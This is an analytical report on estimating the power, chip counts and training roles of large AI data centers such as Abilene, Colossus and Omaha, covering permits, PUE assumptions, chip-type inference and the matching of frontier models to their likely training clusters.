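| January 2026 | xAI | 27 temporary | Running without air permits |
| March 2026 | State permit | 41 permanent | Permitted |
| April 2026 | Complaint by the NAACP, a civil rights group | At least 27 temporary, at least 495 MW | Installed |
| July 2026 | Emails between the regulator and xAI's consultants | 59 temporary, at least 57 of them in Southaven | Installed |
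| July 2026 | State regulator | 69 temporary, about 1,775 MW | Installed |

Emails that Reuters obtained through a public records request showed about twice as many turbines as xAI had acknowledged, partly because the company's figure was six months old and the plant had grown since.

Counting turbines isn't enough to calculate the plant's capacity, because they vary in size by model. The 27 turbines in the NAACP's complaint average about 18 MW each, but the 69 counted by July average almost 26 MW. Multiplying the July count by the earlier average would give 1,265 MW, 29 percent too low.

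Installed capacity also doesn't show how much power the chips use. At Epoch's default peak PUE for xAI (1.4), 1,775 MW could support about 1,270 MW of IT power. Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 in June was 946 MW. Some turbines may have been spares or meant for chips that xAI had not yet installed. Drones can help show which turbines are running. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) used drone images as evidence that xAI was operating turbines without permits.

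The legal dispute is about whether the temporary turbines needed permits. The Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that even temporary turbines need permits if their emissions exceed certain thresholds. Mississippi's regulator disagreed, and the NAACP sued xAI in April. On 30 October, a federal judge ruled that the turbines did not qualify for the mobile-source exemption and let the lawsuit continue. The regulator replied that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it.

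SpaceX agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026). After a hearing on 9 and 10 November, the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines meant to replace them (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). Adding 41 to 69 would therefore overstate the size of the finished plant. Some turbines with state permits are already in use, including eight converted jet engines described in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*.

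### How much gets built

ERCOT has no exact figure for how many of the projects in its queue will never be built. In early 2026, about 7.5 GW had connected to the grid, equal to 3 percent of the 233 GW in the queue. Most of the requests were too recent for their sites to be finished, so this is not a completion rate. But projects accounting for about 128 GW, more than half of the total, had not submitted the studies that ERCOT needs to review them.

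The evidence is better for on-site power plants, because analysts can see in satellite images whether a plant exists. Cleanview counted nearly 60 gas projects, totaling 90 GW, that developers had announced for data centers since the beginning of 2025. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* found that developers had completed only four data centers with on-site power in 18 months. These had a combined capacity of 2 GW, including about 1.5 GW from xAI's turbines.

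Cleanview expects the total to reach 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. Even the higher figure, which assumes that every project with a signed tenant opens on time, is only 14 percent of the announced capacity. That share could grow if more of the projects open after 2027.

Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas, shows that a plan can advance a long way without much construction. Its developer, Fermi America, raised $746 million on the stock market in October 2025. It planned an 11 GW campus and later increased the planned capacity to 17 GW. Fermi expected to open the first million square feet by April 2026 and to generate 1 GW by the end of that year. In February 2026 it announced that it had received its air permit and had almost completed the first phase of construction.

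Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) compared these claims with satellite images. In April, the site looked essentially the same as it had in February, and Fermi had not started on its first building. Fermi had an air permit but no tenant, and without a tenant it couldn't raise the money for construction.

The project has since made some progress. Fermi (2026) announced in June that a contractor had finished excavating the ground for six gas turbines. *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO* (Bleeker, 2026) reports that the company signed its first major customer in August. *Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that it also signed a framework agreement that month for a power complex of about 2.6 GW. At Abilene, Crusoe took 15 months from the start of construction to open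 its first 200 MW. If Fermi had started its first building in August 2026 and matched that pace, the building would open in November 2027, 19 months later than planned.

Projects with much richer owners can stall too. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater data center in January 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that the phase would take longer than planned. A pause doesn't cancel a permit, so an analyst who relied on the original filings would have kept expecting the phase to open on time.

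A site can also depend on a permit for a power plant or the pipeline that fuels it. OpenAI planned a 2.45 GW gas plant for one of its Stargate sites in New Mexico, but the state blocked the pipeline that would have supplied the fuel. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. Nebius needs the plant to deliver seven of the nine blocks of computing capacity in its $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft, so the contract alone would give a misleading date for when those chips come online.

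### Access to records

Local governments in the United States typically put permits in online databases, but some publish few or none. Even with AI tools, Epoch's staff have to check some documents by hand. Other records are available only on request, which is how Reuters got the Southaven emails. An analyst has to know which agency to ask and may wait a long time for an answer. Grid operators' public figures may be too general to use. ERCOT's total, for example, doesn't show which companies made the requests or where they want to build.

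Rules and publication practices vary even more between countries. Where no permit documents are available, analysts have to rely on company statements and satellite images, which may show nothing until construction starts.

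## Converting electrical power into a number of chips

An analyst who knows a site's power in megawatts can estimate its number of chips by dividing by the power each chip needs. That power includes the chip's share of the server, the network and the cooling, so the calculation takes two formulas:

**facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

**chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)**

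Chip power is the thermal design power, roughly the most heat a chip gives off under heavy use. Manufacturers usually list it on the data sheet, and it is 700 watts for an H100 and up to 1,200 watts for each GPU in a GB200. Server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as general-purpose processors and memory. IT overhead covers equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead factor at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and studying Nvidia's reference design for GB200 racks. About 12 percent of IT power therefore goes to equipment other than AI servers.

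Epoch calculates the server overhead of Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' servers, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, which it also took from Nvidia's GB200 racks. An estimate for a Google or Huawei site therefore assumes that the company's servers divide their power the same way Nvidia's do.

With these factors, each GPU in a GB200 needs 1,200 watts × 1.74, or about 2.09 kilowatts of IT power. This can be checked against SpaceX's figures for the first cluster at Colossus 2, which work out to 1.91 kilowatts per GPU. Epoch AI takes those figures to cover only the servers and adds 14 percent for other equipment, which gives 2.18 kilowatts of IT power per GPU, 4 percent above the estimate based on the data sheet.

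Researchers agree less about PUE. Epoch AI's defaults are 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners. Its sources include an average of 1.44 that the Uptime Institute reports for data centers of 30 MW or more, and a SemiAnalysis figure of 1.35 for typical rented data centers with H100s or GB200s. Pilz and colleagues used much lower values, falling from 1.14 in 2023 to 1.10 in 2025. They started from a government estimate that specialized AI data centers had an average PUE 0.29 below the national average in 2023, and subtracted 0.29 from the national average in every other year. For a site with a known facility power, using 1.10 instead of 1.4 raises the estimated number of chips by 27 percent.

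### A full calculation for Abilene

Abilene is a good place to test the formulas because its developer published the number of chips. Crusoe (2025) announced that each of the eight buildings could run "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". The number most likely counts GPUs, as is usual with this product name. R&D World gives a total of up to 400,000 GPUs for the campus, which is also 50,000 per building.

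Epoch's preferred estimate of facility power is 147 MW per building. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power, and dividing that by 2.09 kW per GPU gives about 50,300 GPUs. The table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest of Epoch's six estimates.

| Facility power per building | IT power | GPUs at 2.09 kW each | GPUs at 2.18 kW each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 139 MW | 99 MW | 47,600 | 45,600 |
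| 147 MW | 105 MW | 50,300 | 48,200 |
| 190 MW | 136 MW | 65,000 | 62,400 |

The middle row is within 4 percent of Crusoe's count in both columns. But this is weak evidence for the method, because one of the six estimates came from a chip-based calculation. That calculation starts from 50,000 GPUs and gives 146 MW of facility power, so Epoch may have preferred 147 MW partly because it fits the announced count. An analyst who had only the highest estimate would have overestimated the number of GPUs in each building by 25 to 30 percent.

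Oracle later gave a more independent figure. On its September 2026 earnings call, executive Clay Magouyrk said Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, representing 618 MW, or 103 MW each. An earlier version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed 421 MW for four buildings, or about 105 MW each, an estimate 2 percent too high. At 2.09 kilowatts per GPU, a 103 MW building can power 49,300 GPUs.

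This comparison is valid only if Oracle's 618 MW figure refers to IT power. If it included cooling, each building would have only 74 MW of IT power, enough for about 35,000 GPUs. Epoch AI treats the figure as IT power in its updated entry because Crusoe had reported the same IT power per building.

Crusoe's 2025 announcement seems to use both measures without distinguishing them. It gives "200+ megawatts" for the first two buildings and 1.2 GW for all eight, which works out to 100 MW and 150 MW per building. The smaller figure is close to Oracle's 103 MW, and the larger is close to Epoch's 147 MW of facility power. Treating the 200 MW as facility power would give an estimate of about 34,000 GPUs per building, a third too few.

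The company's PUE target could cause an error in the other direction. *Powering progress* (Chan, 2025), by Crusoe's sustainability director, says its data centers aim for a PUE of 1.2 to 1.3. That is probably an annual average, because 1.2 GW divided by Abilene's 824 MW of IT power is 1.46. Using the target as a peak PUE would give an estimate of 54,000 to 59,000 GPUs for 147 MW.

Power estimates can also rule out some announced counts. According to a 2024 announcement distributed by Business Wire, each building would be able to run up to 100,000 GPUs. At 103 MW of IT power per building, each GPU would get about 1 kilowatt, too little even for an H100 and its share of the server. The reported target of 450,000 GPUs for the finished campus is hard to reconcile with 824 MW, which would provide 1.83 kilowatts per GPU. Epoch's estimate of 1,019,000 H100e corresponds to about 400,000 GPUs. The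 target may include capacity that Oracle did not count, or it may be too high.

### Checking the count at Colossus

An analyst can also start with an announced number of chips, such as xAI's 200,000 H100s and H200s at its first Memphis site, and ask whether the site has enough power for them. Pilz and colleagues put the power requirement there at about 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists 278 MW of IT power for the same chips, or 1.39 kilowatts each. The number of chips that 300 MW could support depends on what the figure includes:

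| Meaning of "300 MW" | IT power | Hopper chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| IT power | 300 MW | 216,000 |
| Facility power, with the 2025 PUE of 1.10 from Pilz and colleagues | 273 MW | 196,000 |
| Facility power, with Epoch's default peak PUE of 1.4 | 214 MW | 154,000 |

xAI's count is plausible in the first two rows. In the last row, the site would be 46,000 chips short. This check could expose a large exaggeration, since 400,000 Hoppers would need about 556 MW of IT power, but it couldn't show whether xAI had 160,000 chips or 200,000.

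The comparison may also be circular. Pilz and colleagues calculated the power of most of their systems by multiplying the number of chips by their thermal design power, a server overhead of 2.03 and the PUE. For 200,000 chips of 700 watts each, this gives 313 MW. If their 300 MW is a rounded result of this calculation, it isn't independent evidence of the number of chips. SpaceX's figure of 130 MW for the first 100,000 H100s is better evidence. Doubling it and adding Epoch's 14 percent for other equipment gives 296 MW of IT power, which matches the table's first row. Epoch AI also presumes that Anthropic meant IT power when it announced "more than 300 MW" at the site in 2026.

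Pilz and colleagues compared their calculated power with reported figures across the dataset and found a correlation of 0.97. But the correlation would have been just as high if every calculated figure had been 10 percent too large. Epoch AI has since lowered the overhead from 2.03 to 1.82, citing the same Nvidia server specifications, which reduces the calculated power for Colossus from 313 to 280 MW.

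Colossus 2 provided a fairer test because the estimate came before the disclosure. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers there, estimated their capacity at roughly 200 MW, and concluded that they could cool about 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX disclosed the same number of chips in its prospectus the following year. But the estimate allows only 1.82 kW per GPU. At 2.09 kW, the chillers would have supported at most 96,000. SemiAnalysis also had some information about xAI's allocation of Nvidia chips, so its estimate may not have depended on the chillers alone.

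### Guessing the type of chip

The owners of Abilene and Colossus disclosed which chips they use, but most owners don't. When they don't, Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of which chips each company owned over time. It takes the date a building began operating, goes back one quarter to allow for installation, and assumes the building contains the chips the company was acquiring then. It would assume a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7, for a Google data center that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025.

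This assumes that a company's newest buildings get a typical mix of its latest chips. A company could instead send all of one generation to a single site, or fill a new building with older chips from elsewhere. Getting the date wrong by a few months can also change the assumed generation.

Epoch AI's figures for Google's Omaha site show how much depends on the guess. Each building there has 79 MW of IT power, but the estimated computing capacity rises steeply with each opening date:

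| Building | Opening date | H100e added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

If Google had filled the third building with the same chips as the second, the building would have 48,000 H100e instead of 111,000. These counts differ by a factor of 2.3 at the same power. By comparison, Epoch's cooling model is usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true power.

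The whole site now has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. Most of the growth would come from better chips, because power rises by only two thirds. Epoch assumes that future GPU clusters will improve by a factor of 1.26 a year. At that rate, starting from the third building, a building opening in July 2028 would have about 2,270 H100e per megawatt. The projection is ambitious because it gives the fifth building more than twice that. Part of the gap may come from older chips in the third building.

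Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia gets much less computing capacity per megawatt than Omaha or Abilene. Epoch AI estimates that its Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips provide 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or about 476 per megawatt. Applying Omaha's current ratio to Horinger would give 143,000 H100e, 76 percent more than Epoch's estimate, and Abilene's ratio of about 1,240 would give 210,000.

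Horinger's ratio is also projected to fall, to about 400 H100e per megawatt by early 2028, because a planned building with newer Ascend 950 chips would add only about 270 per megawatt (37,000 H100e for 135 MW). An analyst therefore can't assume that adding a new generation of chips makes a site more efficient.

The formula also needs the power of each chip, which some companies don't publish. Pilz and colleagues found no thermal design power for Google's TPU v5p or for some Chinese chips. For sites with these chips, an analyst has to guess both the chip type and its power, and an error in either changes the count.

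### Power that the assumed chips don't use

A campus may contain more than one type of chip, so correctly identifying the newest type isn't enough to estimate the site's computing capacity. Colossus 1 has 340 MW of IT power, which Epoch AI divides between 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 GPUs in GB200s, for an estimated total of 230,000 chips and 276,000 H100e. If an analyst assumed that the whole site used H100s, the formula would give about 245,000 chips and 245,000 H100e, a capacity about 11% below Epoch's estimate. Assuming only GB200s would give about 165,000 chips and 416,000 H100e, a capacity about 50% above Epoch's estimate.

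Some sites have finished buildings with empty racks. At Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies each building's reported chip capacity by 76 percent, the reported occupancy of racks in the surrounding development zone. This adjustment lowers the estimate for the operating buildings from about 107,000 H100e to 81,000. But 76 percent is an average for the zone, and the AI buildings could be much fuller or emptier.

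A site can also hold more chips than it can run at once, if the owner installs them before the power or cooling is ready or removes some of the cooling. In September 2025, satellite images of Colossus 1 showed that xAI had removed some of the chillers and hadn't yet connected a new substation. Epoch lowered its estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, then restored the higher figure in November, when it expected the substation to be supplying the building. There is no sign that xAI removed any chips in between, so the number that could run at once would have dropped by thousands while the number installed stayed the same.

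Other servers may also use part of a campus's power. The IT overhead of 1.14 covers only the supporting equipment at an AI site, so it is far too small for a campus that also runs ordinary cloud services. Horinger's North Zone lacks the cooling capacity that Epoch associates with AI, so including its power in the formula would probably count chips that aren't there. For older systems on the Top500 list of supercomputers, the formula would give too few chips, because the list reports average power during a benchmark, which is lower than the peak power the formula uses. Pilz and colleagues therefore multiplied those figures by 1.5, the average ratio they found between peak and average power.

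### Number formats

Epoch AI gives a peak of 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second for Abilene. Because H100e is an 8-bit measure, that peak would be about twice the right figure for a model trained there with 16-bit numbers.

The choice of number format can also change how two sites compare. Epoch AI describes its performance measure as 8-bit "integer or floating point", but most developers train with floating-point numbers, which can represent a much wider range of values. If a chip is fast at 8-bit arithmetic only with integers, its owner may have to train with 16-bit numbers. A site with 100,000 H100e of these chips could then be about half as fast for training as a site with 100,000 H100s running at 8 bits.

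H100e can also hide differences between chip generations. Epoch AI rates two clusters at Colossus 2, one of 110,000 GB200s and one of 110,000 GB300s, at 278,000 H100e each. SpaceX's power figure for the GB300 cluster is 5 percent higher, so that cluster appears slightly less efficient in H100e per watt. The H100e figure doesn't reflect any advantage the GB300 has in memory or in shorter number formats.

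### Why trackers disagree

In early 2026, Epoch and SemiAnalysis disagreed about which AI campus was first to reach 1 GW. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compares their rankings. Epoch named Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, which serves Anthropic. SemiAnalysis ranked that campus fourth and put Google's clusters around Columbus, Ohio, and Omaha in the top two.

Differences in how the sources draw cluster boundaries explain much of the difference. SemiAnalysis treats several campuses as one "AI supercomputer" if fast network links allow them to share a training run, so its Omaha cluster includes Council Bluffs, across the state line in Iowa. Epoch AI usually counts only buildings within about 10 km of each other. SemiAnalysis also includes ordinary cloud computing. It estimates that Google's Columbus sites have more than 1 GW, but only about 500 MW of this is for AI. An analyst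 who converted the full gigawatt into TPUs would count about twice as many as the sites could hold.

Boundaries don't explain the low ranking of New Carlisle itself. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* ranks the sites in the same order as SemiAnalysis. Its fourth site, apparently New Carlisle, has nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips and about 420 to 500 MW in operation. Epoch's latest estimate for New Carlisle is 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e, which would be about 1.2 million chips if they were all Trainium2s. Both estimates imply 0.8 to 1 kilowatt per chip, so they disagree mostly about how much of the campus was running, and Neowin's figures may be older.

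"1 GW" can also mean either IT power or total facility power. Data Center Richness describes Epoch AI's milestone as a gigawatt of IT power, but Epoch's own notes define it as total facility power. Under Epoch's definition, Amazon would need only 833 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The Abilene campus would only ever qualify under Epoch's definition, because its eight buildings have about 1.15 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, but only 824 MW of IT power.

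Trackers can also choose different dates for the same building. Epoch assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after workers finish the roof, unless cooling or power equipment is missing. Ontiveros and colleagues chart the date when the data center is operational and warn that the GPUs start later. Companies use "operational" for either date. Epoch also updates its timelines only when it finds a new image or filing, so a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time its timeline shows it passing 1 GW.

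Epoch AI's pages can rank the same data centers differently. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026), updated on 6 November, puts New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. Later that month, the hub's main page put Colossus 2 first with 1,246 MW. The most likely cause is a new estimate for Colossus 2 that the chart did not yet include. The extra 300 MW could power about 144,000 GPUs in GB200s.

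## Deciding which cluster trained a given model

An analyst can know a campus's power, chips and opening date without knowing which models anyone trained there. To match a model with a cluster, the analyst can apply five tests:

1. The developer owned the cluster, rented it, or had a partner who provided access.
2. The chips were running before training began.
3. The chips are the type the developer used.
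4. The cluster was big enough for the run.
5. Someone with direct knowledge says that the developer trained the model there.

Clearly failing the test for access, timing or chip type rules a cluster out. Failing the size test rules it out only as the sole site of the run. Passing all four tests makes a cluster plausible, but only the fifth test can establish that it trained the model, because a large developer usually has several clusters that would pass the first four.

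Access seldom rules out a cluster, because outsiders can rarely prove that a developer did not rent it. Many contracts are private, and some are surprising. Google pays for capacity at SpaceX's sites, for example, so even a competitor's campus can be a candidate.

### Timing, chip type and size

The timing test starts from the date of release:

**start of training = release date − testing time − run length**

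If a developer released a model on 1 September, after a 100-day run and 45 days of testing, training began around 9 April. A cluster that opened in June could not have done the whole run.

The run length and testing time are usually guesses. Pilz and colleagues estimated when large runs began by subtracting the run length from the publication date. When the developer hadn't published a run length, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the trend in other large runs. They made no allowance for testing, so their start dates are probably too late. This matters little for a chart of long-term growth, but for a single model it could lead to accepting a cluster that opened too late to have trained it.

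Opening dates have errors too. Pilz and colleagues usually dated a cluster's opening from the first report that it existed, and they expect most of these dates to be a few weeks to a few months late. A cluster that seems to have missed the start of a run by one month may therefore have been ready in time. It is safer to exclude a cluster only if it missed the start by several months.

Frequent updates make a model's release date less useful for estimating when it was trained. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came out six weeks after GPT-5.4. Six weeks is short for a large training run, so OpenAI may have trained the two models in parallel or built one on the other. If GPT-5.5 reused an older model's parameters, some of the computation behind it happened well before any date the formula would give.

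A developer can also run different stages of training on different clusters. Current models first learn to predict text, in pretraining, and then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. A cluster that opened too late for pretraining may still have run the reinforcement learning.

Chip type is the clearest basis for ruling out a cluster when both the chips that trained the model and the chips at the cluster are known. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 on GB200s, which rules out Google's Omaha site if all the chips there are TPUs, as Epoch AI believes. But for most sites, Epoch AI infers the chip type from the owner and the opening date, so if a developer's statement conflicts with the inferred type, the inference may be wrong.

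To check size, the analyst divides an estimate of the run's training compute by its utilization and duration to get the peak speed it needed. The invented run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP from earlier needs about 51,000 H100e, which would exclude many older clusters but none of the leading ones. The five sites with the most computing capacity in Epoch AI's hub each have at least 637,000 H100e, more than twelve times the requirement. Pilz and colleagues found a similar margin from 2019 to 2025, when the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed.

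### The 25 largest runs known in March 2025

Pilz and colleagues' finding that about half of the 25 largest runs had a matching cluster, and about a third an officially confirmed one, came from comparing two datasets. They took the runs from Epoch AI's database of notable models, as of 1 March 2025, and looked in their own dataset for a cluster that could have done each one. They also made a list of 25 large Chinese runs, where the share with a match was about two thirds. Counting the entries in both lists gives:

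| Result | Worldwide | China |
|---|---:|---:|
| Match with a cluster reported independently of the run | 6 | 4 |
| Match with a cluster known only from reports of the run | 3 | 4 |
| Matching cluster, but unconfirmed | 3 | 8 |
| No match | 13 | 9 |

The second row is needed because the check could easily have become circular. Pilz and colleagues had used the database of models as a source for their list of clusters. If a cluster is in the dataset only because of a developer's paper on a model, finding it there is no evidence that the dataset is complete. Pilz and colleagues therefore marked these cases separately. Excluding them lowers the worldwide share with a match from 48 to 36 percent.

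Four of the runs show how much the strength of the evidence varies.

xAI's Grok-3 has the firmest match. Colossus opened in September 2024, xAI owned it, and the model came out the following February. Pilz and colleagues list Colossus as the training site without any qualification.

For GPT-4, they list a cluster Microsoft built in Iowa, citing a 2023 news report. They count the run as covered, although their note says only that OpenAI "likely" trained the model there.

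Grok-2's match is unconfirmed. xAI trained the model on Oracle's cloud, and an Oracle cluster of H100s fits the description of the training hardware, but Oracle could have had other clusters that fit equally well. The timing test excludes Colossus, because xAI released Grok-2 in August 2024, a month before the site opened.

Pilz and colleagues found no match for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The dataset is incomplete, so the lack of a good enough candidate doesn't mean the model's hardware was unusual.

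Some of the other matches described as "official confirmation" are less certain than that term suggests. Mistral Large "likely" used Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, and two Llama 3.1 models "presumably" used one of two Meta clusters. The entry for an earlier Llama 3 model lists the same two clusters but doesn't specify which one was used. Of the six matches in the table's first row, only Grok-3's names a single cluster without a hedge.

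The line between an unconfirmed match and no match is also somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 Turbo counts as unmatched, although according to the notes, OpenAI may have trained it on the same cluster as GPT-4. Inflection-2.5 also counts as unmatched, although the dataset includes several of its developer's clusters. Moving both into the unconfirmed group would raise the total from 12 to 14 of the 25, still about half.

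Runs by more open developers were much easier to match to a cluster. All three of Meta's runs have a match, compared with one of OpenAI's four and none of Anthropic's three. The chance of identifying the hardware behind a Claude or GPT model is therefore lower than the overall figure.

The higher share for China comes entirely from unconfirmed matches. The worldwide list has nine runs with a confirmed cluster and three with an unconfirmed match, while the Chinese list has eight of each. Six of the eight unconfirmed Chinese matches are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the difference depends largely on judgments about one company. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the Chinese check because Epoch AI now withholds the clusters' names.

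### The tenant problem

In the simplest case, one company owns a cluster and trains its own models there, as xAI did with Grok-3. More often, a cloud company owns the chips and rents some of them to an AI lab. Epoch AI says these arrangements are often secret.

Financing is one reason the company that trains a model may not appear in the documents that would normally identify a site's owner. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* recounts a report by The Information that OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own sites. Lenders reportedly offered much better terms if a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. OpenAI therefore rented, as it does at Abilene.

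SB Energy, in which SoftBank and OpenAI have both invested, will build and operate a planned 1 GW campus in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI controls the design, including how many chips form a single training unit and how they connect. A permit search that turned up only SB Energy would miss OpenAI, whose design decisions determine what kind of training the site can do.

How much of a campus a laboratory rents matters as much as which laboratory rents it. If a laboratory rents 50,000 of the 200,000 chips on a campus, an analyst who assigns it the whole campus overstates its capacity by a factor of four, which makes the size test too easy to pass. Several laboratories may also use the same campus, in which case the access test can't distinguish between them.

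Tenants can also change. xAI trained Grok-3 on Colossus 1, but Anthropic now rents the cluster for inference. Someone who looked up only the current tenant could mistakenly credit Anthropic with the hardware behind Grok-3. The access test has to use the tenant at the time of the run, which means finding contracts or announcements from that period.

Knowing which company was using a site when a model was trained doesn't show that the model was trained there. Epoch AI warns that the data centers in its hub may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models, so a site listed as "User: Anthropic" could be used for many training runs or only for serving models to customers.

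### Runs spread over several sites

Google reported training Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips in more than one data center. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4.5 in 2025. *GPT 4.5*, a page of Glenn Lockwood's technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the necessary computing power "was not available as part of one cluster" and that OpenAI "had to go to multicluster training". Two clusters could share a campus, but OpenAI is known to have trained across several campuses.

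Whether this works depends on how much data the chips must exchange and how often. NVIDIA describes two kinds of traffic in the training of mixture-of-experts models, the design most frontier developers now use. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, spread across different GPUs, and each token passes through only a few of them. In every expert layer, the system must send each token to its experts and collect the results, both when the model makes its predictions and when it computes the corrections. The GPUs can't continue until this exchange finishes.

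The other kind of traffic is gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters. A large run trains many copies of the model at once on different data. At the end of each training step, the copies combine their gradients so they all make the same update. This traffic is lighter and less frequent than the first kind. In Nvidia's GB300 racks, each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth within the rack but only 0.1 terabytes (800 gigabits) per second beyond it.

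The same division makes it practical to train across sites. Each site can hold complete copies of the model, keep the expert traffic within its racks, and send only gradients to the other site. The bandwidth needed between two sites is roughly:

**bandwidth = parameters × bits per gradient ÷ seconds per step**

A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, has about 1.3 terabytes of gradients at 16 bits each. If two sites train it together, each site adds up the gradients from all its own copies of the model and sends the total to the other at every step. To finish within a 10-second step, the link must carry about 1.1 terabits per second in each direction, little more than the bandwidth Nvidia gives one GPU for traffic outside its rack. One-second steps would require ten times as much, and a larger model would need proportionally more.

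Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fiber. That delay would barely affect one exchange of gradients per step. But if the experts were split between the sites, a model with 60 expert layers would need about 240 one-way trips for each batch of tokens. The delay alone would add 1.2 seconds per batch, during which many of the chips might be idle.

The link must also be reliable. NVIDIA notes that one slow connection can delay an entire training step, and with two campuses, a fault at either can stall both. Developers can reduce this problem by exchanging gradients between the sites less often, but the copies of the model then diverge between exchanges, which may make training less effective.

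Some companies now build data centers for training across several sites. Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on the same jobs over a dedicated long-distance network. StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*, a summary of an OpenAI podcast episode, describes the Fairwater sites as being for OpenAI. Google's linked sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs are another example.

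A campus's peak performance therefore limits what that campus can contribute to a run, but not the run's total compute. Abilene has an estimated 1,019,000 H100e and Fairwater Atlanta 769,000. If OpenAI could use all of both, with a fast enough link between them, the upper limit would be 75 percent higher than for Abilene alone. When an analyst doesn't know which sites have such links, the only safe upper limit is the combined peak performance of all the hardware the developer owns or rents.

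Training across sites also weakens the matching tests. A cluster too small for the whole run may have done part of it, and confirming that a developer used one site doesn't rule out others. Pilz and colleagues say their dataset doesn't record when a developer combined several clusters for one run. They expect the practice to spread, because a single site may not get enough power for the largest future runs.

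### Leading models of 2026

The table shows how strongly each model is linked to its most likely training site. "Confirmed" means the developer has identified the site, "plausible" means the site passes the other tests as far as the available evidence shows, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence to choose a site.

| Model | Candidate site | Main evidence | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Abilene | OpenAI named the site, cloud and chips | Confirmed |
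| GPT-6 Astra | Abilene | OpenAI named its Stargate site in Texas | Confirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Abilene | Same developer and model line as GPT-6 Astra | Plausible |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | New Carlisle | Anthropic uses the site; size and timing fit | Plausible |
| Gemini 4 models | One or more Google campuses | Google owns many large TPU sites | Unknown |
| Latest Grok models | Colossus 2 | xAI's parent company owns the site and built it for training | Plausible |

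OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.5 is the most complete. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published six days after the model's release, says OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, on Oracle's cloud, with GB200 systems. That settles the site and the chip type, but not the number of chips, the dates or whether every stage of training took place there.

On 11 March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training at Abilene what he hoped would be the best model in the world, but he did not name it. He could have meant GPT-5.5, which came out six weeks later, or GPT-6 Astra, which may also have been in training at the time. His remark alone confirms that OpenAI was using Abilene for training, but not which model it was training there.

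OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Stargate has three locations in Texas, so the statement doesn't identify the campus, but the timing test does. Only Abilene was operating when Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reviewed the program in April; the other two Texas sites were still under construction. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) also names Abilene.

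A post by Nvidia's chief executive supports the identification of the chip type. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes the post, which describes the hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". The article wrongly describes this as a count of "server racks", but it also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

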